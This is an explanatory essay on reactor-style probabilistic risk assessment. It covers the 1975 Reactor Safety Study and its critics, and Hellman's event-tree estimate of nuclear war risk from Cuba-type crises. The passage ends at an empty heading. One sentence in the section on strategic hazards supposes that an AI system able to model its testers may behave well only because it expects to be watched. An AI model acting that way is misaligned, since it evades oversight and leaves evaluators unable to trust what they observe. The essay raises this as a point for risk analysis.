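# Using Reactor-Style Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear War and Advanced AI

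## What reactor risk assessment does and why it was tried on nuclear war

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely and how severe a rare accident is by breaking it into smaller events and combining their probabilities. Engineers developed it for nuclear power plants in the early 1970s. Analysts have since applied it to spacecraft and chemical weapons disposal, and then to hazards that are not machines, including terrorism, the failure of nuclear deterrence and, most recently, advanced AI.

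Reactor engineers and people who study nuclear war both want to estimate how often something will happen that has not happened yet. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the first large study of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At the time, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without any fuel melting. That record was only weak evidence of safety. If reactors melted down once every 200 reactor-years on average, a record that long would still be clean more than a third of the time. With the 100 plants that Rasmussen's team expected by about 1980, the same rate would mean a meltdown every two years on average.

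The record for nuclear war is even thinner. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a book chapter on applying the method to deterrence, Martin Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and counts 66 years without a nuclear war. He compares each year to a coin toss, with heads meaning war, and every toss so far has come up tails. This record does very little to distinguish a 1% annual chance of war from a chance of one in 100 million. A run of 66 years without war would happen about half the time at 1% a year (0.99^66 ≈ 0.52) and almost always at one in 100 million. At 1% a year, a child born today is more likely than not to see a nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime, whereas a risk of one in 100 million is about as worrying as an asteroid large enough to end the species.

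### How the method works

Reactor risk assessment instead counts the smaller failures that would have to occur together to cause a catastrophe, because those failures do happen and people keep records of them. A simplified reactor illustrates the method.

The analysis starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that could lead to an accident, and its rate per year. Suppose a cooling pipe at the toy plant breaks once in 1,000 years. Even after the reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and will melt it unless water keeps flowing over it. So the plant has two emergency pumps, A and B, either of which can cool the fuel alone. Each fails to start one time in 100.

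An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a pipe break, and branches forward to the possible outcomes. At each branch a system works or fails, and the probability of each result depends on what has already happened along the path. Multiplying the rate of pipe breaks by the probabilities along a path gives the rate at which the plant follows that path.

| Path after the pipe breaks | Branch probabilities | Rate per year |
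|---|---|---|
| Pump A starts, fuel stays cool | 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| A fails, pump B starts, fuel stays cool | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0000099 |
| A fails, B fails, fuel melts | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0000001 |

The bottom row gives a rate of one accident in ten million years. That rate holds only if the pumps fail independently, meaning that pump B still has a one in 100 chance of failing when pump A has failed. If the pumps shared a room, their failures would not be independent, because one flood could disable both.

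The one in 100 needs a source too. If nobody has good data on the whole pump, the analyst can draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an unwanted outcome, through AND and OR gates, to the failures that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Suppose the motor fails to start 4 times in 1,000, a valve sticks shut 5 times in 1,000, and once in 1,000 a technician has left the pump switched off after a test. Any of these stops the pump, so the chances add up to about 10 in 1,000, or one in 100. (Adding double-counts the cases where two things go wrong together, but with numbers this small the error is trivial.) An AND gate joins causes that must all occur. "No emergency cooling" requires both pumps to be out, so the chances multiply, to one in 10,000.

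Rasmussen's team combined the two diagrams in this way. Event trees laid out thousands of accident paths, and fault trees gave the chance that each safety system on a path would fail. The inputs were failure data on pumps, pipes and valves, and estimates of operator and maintenance errors. According to the NRC report, these can be used to estimate the likelihood of system failure "even where no data on total system failure ...". Adding up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a melted core gave about one melt per 20,000 years for each reactor.

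In the toy case, measuring a rate of one accident in ten million years directly would mean watching the plant for tens of millions of years. Learning that a pump fails one time in 100 takes some hundreds or thousands of test starts, and similar pumps in coal plants and chemical works can also provide data. The tree also shows where to spend money. Halving the number of pipe breaks halves the accident rate, whereas adding a third pump cuts it a hundredfold, to one accident in a billion years, if that pump also fails independently. But the analyst has to assume that the tree contains the paths that matter and that each branch probability is right for the situation in which the branch arises.

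### What it means for deterrence to fail

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that the attacker could not gain from it. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, which opens a nuclear war and aims to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces, from a second strike, which is the retaliation by the state that was attacked. Much of this vocabulary comes from analysts at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In the 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara made "assured destruction" the announced standard, which required the United States to have enough weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. The Soviet Union took a similar approach. A deterrence failure is the outbreak of nuclear war between states that had relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent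 it.

Hellman argues that "the probability of a nuclear war" means nothing without a time period, so he uses the annual probability that deterrence fails. If that probability, *p*, stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a 2012 course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman calculates that an annual probability of 0.1% comes to roughly 10% over a century, and 1% to about 63%.

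An annual risk figure for deterrence is an average over very unequal years. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles on the island, probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk of the past 66 years, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. He treats all future years alike because nobody can say when the next such month will come. That is reasonable for choosing a policy for the coming decades, but the average would be a poor guide to the risk in any particular week.

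He wanted the number because of a dispute between two former defense secretaries. James Schlesinger held that the United States would depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while McNamara held that such dependence "will destroy nations". Part of their disagreement is about how often deterrence would fail. Relying on it indefinitely is reasonable if it fails once in 100 million years, but not if the chance of failure is 1% a year. These rates differ by a factor of a million, so an estimate could be off by ten or even a hundred times, far more error than reactor regulators allow themselves, and still distinguish between them.

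### How the method travelled

Fault trees began with nuclear weapons. Bell Labs created them in 1962 for the US ballistic missile program, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock (2021). By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had already struggled to estimate the odds of a reactor disaster. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory calculated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people. A poll of experts put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but the commission admitted that nobody knew the real odds. The AEC had the study redone in the mid-1960s. One contractor worked from scanty operating records and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second estimate used judgment, some failure data and system diagrams, and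 ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion. The AEC did not publish the updated study.

In March 1972, when Schlesinger was its chairman, the AEC interviewed Rasmussen, who proposed to use fault trees, faster computers and the growing body of operating data. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The newly formed NRC published the report, often cited by its number, WASH-1400, in October 1975. Critics attacked its calculations so strongly that the NRC rejected part of it in 1979. But the accident at Three Mile Island that year involved weaknesses that Rasmussen's team had identified, and the method regained credibility.

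The first applications of the method to nuclear war stayed close to engineering. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a committee survey requested by the US government, lists a reliability model of the command and control of US nuclear forces by Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) among the method's descendants. That model did not estimate how often deterrence as a whole would fail.

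After the attacks of September 2001, the newly created Department of Homeland Security adopted PRA for terrorism, including nuclear terrorism. An event tree for nuclear terrorism might begin with terrorists acquiring fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, then follow them as they process it, build a device and use it. Officials of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, told the National Academies committee that dividing the risk into steps helps because analysts may be more confident about some steps than others and can concentrate on the ones they are less sure of. The tree resembles one for a reactor accident, except that people are deliberately trying to complete the sequence.

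Hellman made his own attempt in March 2008 with *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. In the abstract, he called it striking that no risk analyses of deterrence existed before. He considered a single kind of trigger, a crisis over Cuba, and divided the path to war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon in it, and escalation to full-scale war. The first step corresponds to the pipe break in a reactor analysis, and the other three correspond to the branches that follow.

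Hellman's favourite illustration of why this could work, even though nobody has ever seen the last two steps, is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had never had a fatal crash until July 2000, when a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. The first two of those events had happened before. Concorde tires had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Each of those failures was a near miss, an event that went part of the way toward a catastrophe and stopped. An analyst could have estimated the first two branch probabilities from the Concorde's own history and the other two from fires on other aircraft.

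Hellman proposes the same approach for deterrence. Past crises would supply data for the early branches. For the late ones, analysts could look at how often deterrence without nuclear weapons has failed, with the outbreak of the First World War as a possible case, and at war games that ended in nuclear exchanges. Evidence from other cases is much less reliable here than it was for the Concorde, because burning fuel obeys the same physics on any aircraft. Deterrence theorists disagree about whether the behavior of rulers in 1914, who did not face nuclear retaliation, is evidence about how a president who does would act.

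Most recently, PRA has been applied to AI. Since 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it to trace paths from what an AI system can do to harms in society. They give the risk in broad bands and write out their assumptions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from the 1975 reactor study, but warn that the classical method depends on analysts being able to list in advance the ways a system may fail, which fits AI badly.

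### A pump does not choose

Hellman knew that the analogy with reactors was imperfect. A cooling pump, he pointed out, usually either works or does not, while crises vary in severity and human factors enter nearly everywhere. Finer categories and more data might address those difficulties, but more data may not solve the problem of predicting people's choices. A pump's one-in-100 chance of failure stays the same whether or not engineers install a second pump or publish their estimate, whereas leaders may act differently because of safeguards or published estimates.

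Strategic hazards are those whose course depends on agents who choose based on what they expect others to do. A leader in a crisis decides whether to strike based partly on what he thinks the other side is about to do. An attacker who learns which route the defenders watch can take another. An AI system that can model the people testing it may behave well because it expects them to be looking.

The third pump made the toy plant a hundred times safer, and a government might add missiles for the same reason, as one more layer of protection. It might also make them accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling explained how this could go wrong, in an argument that the National Academies committee retells. If each side would do better by striking first, and each suspects that the other has noticed this, either may decide in a crisis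 that waiting is too dangerous. The new missiles have then made the attack they were meant to prevent more likely by changing what the other side believes, whereas an extra pump cannot make a pipe more likely to break in this way.

So anyone who applies PRA to war, terrorism or AI has to ask what a branch probability means when the event on the branch is a decision made by someone who is watching the people who drew the tree.

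## What makes a reactor estimate credible, and where it has been disputed

Even for reactors, where most of the branches in the analysis concern pumps and valves, engineers argued for years about how much to trust the estimates. A reactor estimate relies on failure data for the parts, a nearly complete list of the paths to an accident, knowledge of how one failure makes another more likely, and human actions that can be modeled as errors with a steady rate. Critics of the 1975 study found fault with all four.

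### Two plants and one headline number

Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail. Surry 1 in Virginia is a pressurized water reactor, in which the water cooling the fuel stays liquid under high pressure. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling water reactor, in which that water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. The team then extended the results to all 100 expected plants, adjusting somewhat for local weather and population.

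According to the NRC report, two broad kinds of initiating event can lead to melted fuel. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a rupture in the pipes, pumps, valves or vessel drains the normal cooling water, and the emergency cooling system has to replace it. A transient is any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. The core can then melt if the shutdown system fails or if all the systems that remove the remaining heat fail.

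The estimate of one core melt per 20,000 years for each reactor had an uncertainty factor of five in either direction, giving a range of one per 4,000 years to one per 100,000 years. For 100 reactors, the central estimate meant one melt every 200 years. The team did not expect a typical melt to kill anyone, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity for a while. The team calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. For all 100 plants together, it put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, which it said was also the chance of a meteorite killing that many people in an American city.

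In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the AEC's regulatory staff substantially agreed that the risk was very low, though they thought some of the consequence calculations optimistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an outside critic, challenged the study at length in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, deliberately including past critics and past defenders. The group published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

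### Failure data for the parts

American reactors had not run long enough to show how often each kind of valve or pipe fails, so Rasmussen's team added records from similar equipment outside the nuclear industry. Lewis and colleagues accepted this as the best anyone could do. But a valve in a chemical works does not operate under the conditions of a reactor accident, so its record may understate how often the same valve would fail in one. In some cases the team derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. Its estimates for pipe failures spanned several powers of ten, and any error in a pipe-break rate carries over to the estimated accident rate.

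Where records were lacking, Rasmussen's team used engineers' judgment. The review group defended this practice by pointing to horse racing, where the starting odds are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. But handicappers have seen a great many races, and the group worried about judgment with no experience behind it. Its example was a rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core. The team had concluded from experience with other pressure vessels that such a rupture was too unlikely to affect the total.

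The study also used two plants to represent a hundred. Its boiling water reactor had a device that automatically stops certain pumps if the reactor fails to shut down, and this cut the calculated chance of a melt in that situation tenfold. Many other reactors lacked the device in 1975, and some still lacked it three years later. The review group objected that Rasmussen's team had not estimated the extra uncertainty from extending the results to other plants.

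### The list of accident paths

An accident path left out of the analysis adds nothing to the estimated risk, however likely it is. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list of paths complete, but argued that physics kept the list short. The analysts knew where all the radioactivity in a plant was, a large release could occur only if the fuel melted, and they understood the few conditions that could melt it. So they could work backward from those conditions instead of trying to imagine every mishap.

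Jackson and colleagues, writing about AI, count nuclear power among the fields where analysts can specify and bound the ways a system fails. Lewis and colleagues were less sure. They treated a missing failure path as important only if it would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found such a path since 1975, and some members argued that early signs of any major omission should have appeared after several hundred reactor-years. Other members had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown failure paths of so complex a machine and be confident that the total risk was well below the level the operating record already ruled out.

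The review group said that a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama might be an exception to its statement that nothing had turned up. The fire broke out on March 22, 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its report, and disabled various safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the reactor at low pressure. The only remaining source of water was a small pump in the control rod machinery, which could not have kept up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time. The study does not list fire as an important cause of accidents, and the review group was also not convinced that the team was right to treat earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible.

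Rasmussen's team had added an analysis of the fire to its final report, estimating a one in 300 chance that such a fire would melt the core. The last four relief valves had failed at five and a half hours. The analysts treated this as a random failure with an average time of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance that it would have come sooner. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped working when repeated use emptied it. The review group compared this to observing that a car travels 250 miles on a tank of gas and concluding that it has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

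For the same reason the group would not say whether Browns Ferry was a near miss. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss, because the landing place is random and could as easily have been closer. The cars that pass within five feet on a two-way street are not near misses, because their drivers are steering. To turn an event that stopped short into a probability, an analyst has to identify what in it was actually left to chance. (In an international crisis, leaders are steering too.)

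### Failures that come together

The toy plant's one-in-10,000 chance of losing both pumps depends on their one-in-100 failures being independent. But a flood in a shared room or a bad batch of bearings could disable both. When several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from such causes, both pumps fail for a shared reason one time in 1,000 (a tenth of 0.01). The remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each pump, are still independent and coincide about 8 times in 100,000. The total is 0.00108, or about one joint failure in 900. That is about eleven times the independent figure, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

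| Emergency pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

When pumps can fail from a shared cause, adding a third reduces the chance of losing all cooling by only about 7%. Moving the pumps to separate rooms would help more. If that cut the portion of failures that are shared from a tenth to a hundredth, two pumps would fail together about one time in 5,000.

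All of this depends on the tenth, and data on joint failures are much scarcer than data on single ones. Rasmussen's team gave the problem its own appendix in the NRC report, and its solution became one of the most heavily criticized parts of the study. Operators stop the chain reaction in a boiling water reactor by pushing control rods into the core, and the team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion times. If one rod failure in 100 also disabled the neighbors, all three would fail once in a million times. The team used these figures as its lower and upper bounds and chose the value halfway between them in powers of ten, one in a billion.

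Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason why the truth should lie halfway between the two bounds. An ordinary average of the same two numbers is close to one in a million, several hundred times higher. They preferred a later calculation by NRC staff for the whole shutdown system, which was based on a real failure found during a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, or about 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a broken system stays broken for two weeks on average, or 1/26 of a year. The chance that the system is broken when needed is therefore about 0.0015 ÷ 26, or 6 in 100,000, which was four to five times the study's figure. A single event is weak evidence, but readers can at least see where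 the staff's number comes from.

### Operators as parts that fail

Human reliability analysis estimates how often operators and technicians make mistakes. An analyst divides a job into steps and estimates how often a trained person gets each one wrong. The analyst raises the estimate for stress, haste or a confusing control panel, and lowers it if somebody else is likely to catch the mistake. In the toy plant, a technician left a pump switched off after a test one time in 1,000. That figure might combine a one-in-100 chance that the technician skips the last line of the checklist with a one-in-ten chance that a supervisor misses the omission.

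Slips can also share a cause. Suppose the same technician tests both pumps on the same afternoon. If a technician who forgets to switch on pump A has an even chance of forgetting pump B too, these mistakes leave the plant without emergency cooling one time in 2,000, five times as often as all the independent failures combined. A similar failure happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When its second reactor lost its normal water supply on March 28, 1979, the emergency pumps started, but valves on both emergency lines were shut, most likely since a test two days earlier. Operators noticed after eight minutes, and the delay probably made little difference.

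The damage resulted from the operators' decision to cut back the emergency flow of cooling water, after which about half the core melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing water through it, but their instruments led them to believe that the system held too much. The operators had followed their training for the situation they thought they were in, and had not skipped a step or turned the wrong switch.

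A slip can have a rate because the same task comes up thousands of times, the right action is known in advance, and nobody wants to get it wrong. To put a probability on what the operators did at Three Mile Island, an analyst would have had to work out what they would believe, given those instruments, and what they would do about it. The answer would also have stopped being true soon afterward, since after March 1979 operators everywhere learned about the accident and regulators changed their training. (A leader deciding whether to launch is much further from the thousands of similar cases that a rate requires.)

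Decisions can also prevent accidents. At Browns Ferry, the operators kept the core covered by using equipment in ways its designers had not intended. Lewis and colleagues considered the study's failure to credit such improvisation a major reason its risk figures might be too high. Leaving decisions out of the trees could therefore make the total too high or too low.

Analysts have since expanded the method's treatment of human error. The National Academies committee describes newer risk assessments that include organizational errors, both as influences that make several components more likely to fail and as separate failure modes. These assessments account for managers who neglect maintenance, but they still model people as trying to keep the plant safe and sometimes failing.

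### Sabotage

The executive summary of the NRC study covers failures of parts and people, as well as outside forces such as earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. It never mentions sabotage, though a saboteur might close the same valve as a forgetful technician, so the one-in-20,000 figure is best read as a rate for accidents alone. Lewis and colleagues discussed sabotage and war as "acts of violence", outside their chapters on method.

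The toy plant shows why multiplying the rates of chance failures does not work for sabotage. Both pumps rarely fail by chance, but a saboteur who has disabled pump A goes on to pump B because he knows that one is not enough. He can also break the pipe himself instead of waiting 1,000 years for it to break. Suppose that someone attempts this once in 10,000 years of the plant's operation and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. That adds one melt in a million years, which would roughly double the accident rate of the plant with two pumps and a shared cause. The analyst cannot get either of those two numbers from pump tests, and both may change once attackers learn how the plant is protected.

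### What the review concluded about the uncertainty

Lewis and colleagues called the combination of fault trees and event trees "sound" and said that the NRC should use it more widely, though von Hippel again doubted that it could show with high confidence that melts were very rare. The method had already identified the largest single contributor to the melt risk of the pressurized water reactor, a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, and engineers had dealt with it at the affected plants. The study had also ranked transients, small leaks and human errors among the important contributors to risk. The group complained that the NRC had not changed its research and regulatory priorities to match, six months before all three combined in the accident at Three Mile Island.

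Their main complaint was that the study understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the one-in-20,000 figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error margin of a factor of five was too small. They had no time to work out a better one. Besides the thin data and the treatment of common causes, they blamed poor statistics and a failure to carry some of the errors through to the final result. They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not properly check it. The NRC's summary of the review repeated the criticism that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound comments.

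In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. He thought Rasmussen himself accepted that he had understated the uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary. It also said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

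The study's defenders replied that its errors mostly overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* set the Lewis findings beside earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization. It concluded that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most and had most likely overstated it by a factor of 12. That would change the headline figure to no worse than one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, and more probably one in 240,000. But it also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, a criticism Lewis's group had made without estimating the size of the error.

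### The accident record

NRC staff had counted 659 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. The chance of a core melt in that time was about one in 30 at the study's central figure, about 15% at the upper end of its range (one in 4,000 per year), and one in 360 at the defenders' most likely value (one in 240,000 per year). The accident therefore counted against the defenders' value but was only mildly surprising under the study's central figure. Its consequences fitted well with the study's prediction that a typical melt would cause less than one death, since the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

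Two later accidents were much worse. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, a reactor exploded after operators disabled safety systems while trying to complete a test. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. The cores of all three reactors that had been running melted. Their cooling systems were separate but failed from a shared cause, like the two pumps in one room in the toy plant.

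The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's central figure of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, that would produce about one melt. There have been three accidents, in which five cores melted, not counting a few smaller events in which only some of the fuel melted. If the central figure were correct, three or more accidents would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Five cores in 20,000 reactor-years is one in 4,000, which is the upper end of the study's range.

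A defender can fairly say that this compares the study with plants it never covered. Chernobyl's reactor had a different design and lacked the kind of containment building that American plants have. Fukushima's reactors were boiling water reactors like Peach Bottom's, but they stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis. American plants alone have had one melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. The study's figure predicts about a quarter of a melt over that time, which gives a 22% chance of at least one. A critic can answer that the exclusions were made after the accidents, and that a fire, a misread instrument and a flood are the kinds of event that Lewis's group feared the trees might handle badly.

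The American record cannot settle the argument, because one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 reactor-years. The rate has also shifted over time because regulators changed the plants after each accident.

The NRC has continued to use the method. In 1989 it published a draft successor to the study, which it describes as an update and extension covering five plants, and this time the commissioners ordered a peer review. The NRC says its regulators now combine the calculated probabilities with engineering judgment rather than relying on the probabilities alone.

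## An event tree for crises that lead to nuclear war

Martin Hellman built his 2008 model alone, so he counted only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba and left out every other beginning, such as a crisis over Georgia or an act of nuclear terrorism. He therefore calls his result a lower bound, a figure that the true risk should exceed. (That holds only if the inputs he did use are not too high.)

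### The four inputs

Hellman's course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, goes through the model one step at a time.

| Step | Hellman's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% a year |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% a year |
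| That use grows into full-scale nuclear war | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |

For the first input, Hellman found three possible initiating events in the 50 years from about 1960. First, the United States began placing missiles in Turkey in 1961, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a motive for putting his own in Cuba. Second, in the 1980s President Reagan threatened to reimpose the naval blockade of Cuba, which the United States had lifted in return for the removal of the Soviet missiles. Hellman thinks the Soviets might have responded by threatening to bring the missiles back. Third, the United States planned a missile defense system in eastern Europe, which Russia opposed. This last event looked less far-fetched in July 2008, four months after the paper came out, when some in the Russian military threatened to respond to the plan by basing nuclear-capable bombers in Cuba,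 though Russia did not go ahead.

The second input is one in three because only one of the three events, the Turkish missiles, led to a major crisis. Hellman considered lowering it, since leaders might have learned from 1962. But the two later events suggested that they had not learned enough, so he kept it at one in three. Multiplying the first two inputs gives 2% a year, or one crisis like Cuba every 50 years.

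The product is the historical rate of one crisis in 50 years, because the number of initiating events cancels out. If Hellman had found six of them, the first input would have been 12% a year and the second one in six, and the product would still have been 2%. A reactor analyst gains more from this kind of split, because the rate of pipe breaks and the failure rate of pumps come from separate records. Here both inputs come from the same 50 years and depend on a single crisis. One crisis in 50 years is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one in 2,000 years to one in nine years. Hellman allows for some of this uncertainty, saying that 1% or 4% a year would also be arguable.

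The third input can't be estimated from historical frequency, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since deterrence began. People who took part in the Cuban crisis put its odds of ending in war anywhere from about 1% to 50%. Hellman discounted the most optimistic estimates because American officials had not known that Soviet submarines near the blockade carried nuclear torpedoes, which Americans learned only in 2002. Nor had they known that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which many of Kennedy's advisers wanted. Hellman settled on 10% to 50%.

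In his later book chapter, Hellman recalls the range for this input as 1% to 50%, but the handout and a Stanford press article by Blackman (2009), *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, both give 10% to 50%. The published result shows that the lower limit was 10%. In a summary of the 2008 paper, Hellman gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year, and 2% × 10% × 10% is 0.02%. A lower limit of 1% would have made the bottom of the range 0.002%. In the chapter, Hellman was probably remembering the participants' lowest estimate, which he had considered and rejected.

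The fourth input repeats the range of the third. Hellman suspected that this step might be unnecessary, because some participants seem to have meant full-scale war when they gave their odds. In that case the answer would be the 0.2% to 1% a year in the third row of the table. He included the step anyway to avoid seeming alarmist.

Over a 78-year lifetime, the final range gives a risk of between 1.5% and one in three. The highest annual figure is 25 times the lowest, and all of that spread comes from the two steps that have never happened, since Hellman held the rate of crises at 2% a year. If he had varied it between his own figures of 1% and 4%, the range would have run from 0.01% to 1% a year. The online post *Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk from paper by Hellman* reproduces parts of the paper's appendix, where Hellman put the risk from all causes at about 1% a year. That is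 twice his upper limit for crises like the Cuban one alone, and he did not calculate it from the tree.

Hellman also compared his range with the risk of living near nuclear power plants. He took a modern plant's chance of catastrophic failure to be at most one in a million per year, so 0.02% to 0.5% equals the risk from 200 to 5,000 plants. But one in a million is a design goal. The world's reactors have had two very large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, his range equals the risk from two to 50 plants. Hellman left Chernobyl out because its reactor had no containment building.

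### Near misses as data

Some critics object that nobody can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. Hellman replies that the years without nuclear war contain more information than a count of wars. He returns to the coin that has landed on tails every year. If it dropped flat each time, the record would support Schlesinger's confidence in deterrence, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, as Hellman says it clearly did in 1962, the record would support McNamara.

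The annual chance of nuclear war is at least the rate of crises like the Cuban missile crisis multiplied by the chance that each one ends in war. Suppose the Cuban crisis had a 10% chance of ending in war. If the annual chance of war were one in 100 million, crises that dangerous could occur no more than once in ten million years, and the chance of seeing one in 66 years would be about one in 150,000. A single crisis of that kind therefore practically rules out a figure that low, which 66 years without nuclear war cannot do. But this conclusion depends heavily on the 10%. If the chance of war in 1962 was one in a million, because both leaders were determined to find a way out, such a crisis could happen once a century without pushing the annual risk above one in 100 million.

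Hellman uses the Concorde to show how an analyst can learn from teeters. Until its one crash, the Concorde had the best safety record of any airliner. Afterward its fatality rate was about 40 times that of slower jets, because Concordes had flown so little. Burst tires and punctured fuel tanks were a steadier guide to the risk than the count of crashes, and they were available years earlier. An analyst could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the probabilities of the later steps toward a crash, correcting for differences in airflow and sources of ignition.

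Hellman thinks that a risk assessment might well have led to the grounding of the fleet, though he admits that hindsight makes such judgments easy. Besides the tires, there were other warnings. Concordes had lost pieces of their control surfaces in flight several times, and the day before the crash Air France found cracks in the wings of four of its six aircraft. An analyst would have had to weigh all of these warnings without knowing which problem would cause a crash.

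For nuclear war, Hellman tries to estimate probabilities from similar partial failures. On October 27, 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to one of the crew, the captain thought that war might already have started and ordered his men to arm the nuclear torpedo, but another officer talked him down. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that they would have used it, because one of the two officers wanted to. In his other example, from June 1999, the American general Wesley Clark gave an order that his British subordinate, Mike Jackson, feared would lead to combat with Russian troops at the airport in Pristina, Kosovo. Jackson refused, telling Clark he would not start World War III for him. Since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman's rough first estimate is a 50% chance that an officer in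 Jackson's place would have agreed with Clark. He adds that analysts would still have to estimate the chance that combat would have followed.

Lewis's review group would have asked what role chance played in these episodes, since the officers were making decisions, like the drivers in the group's example of the two-way street. One possible reply is that chance helped determine which officers were present. The submarine might have sailed without the officer who calmed its captain, and another general might have obeyed Clark. On that reading, 25% and 50% estimate how often a different person would have acted differently. Both estimates are very weak, because each comes from two people, and the first also depends on one crew member's account.

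It can also be hard to decide which events count as near misses. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, a report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes many moments in the Cuban crisis that could have escalated, some through incomplete information and others through mistakes or the actions of subordinates, but it leaves open whether these moments are evidence about how often deterrence fails. Experts also disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that simulated the release of the alliance's nuclear weapons. Former defense secretary Robert Gates called it potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War, while Mark Kramer of Harvard has dismissed such claims as a myth.

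Andrew Bennett, who contributed to the same Johns Hopkins volume as Hellman, warns that lists of close calls will stay biased and incomplete because governments keep some records secret. He thinks a fuller list could still help set a lower bound on the risk, since there are presumably more close calls than the public knows about. That works if the listed events were really dangerous, because mistaking harmless incidents for close calls makes the risk look too high.

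### Fewer steps and a rougher answer

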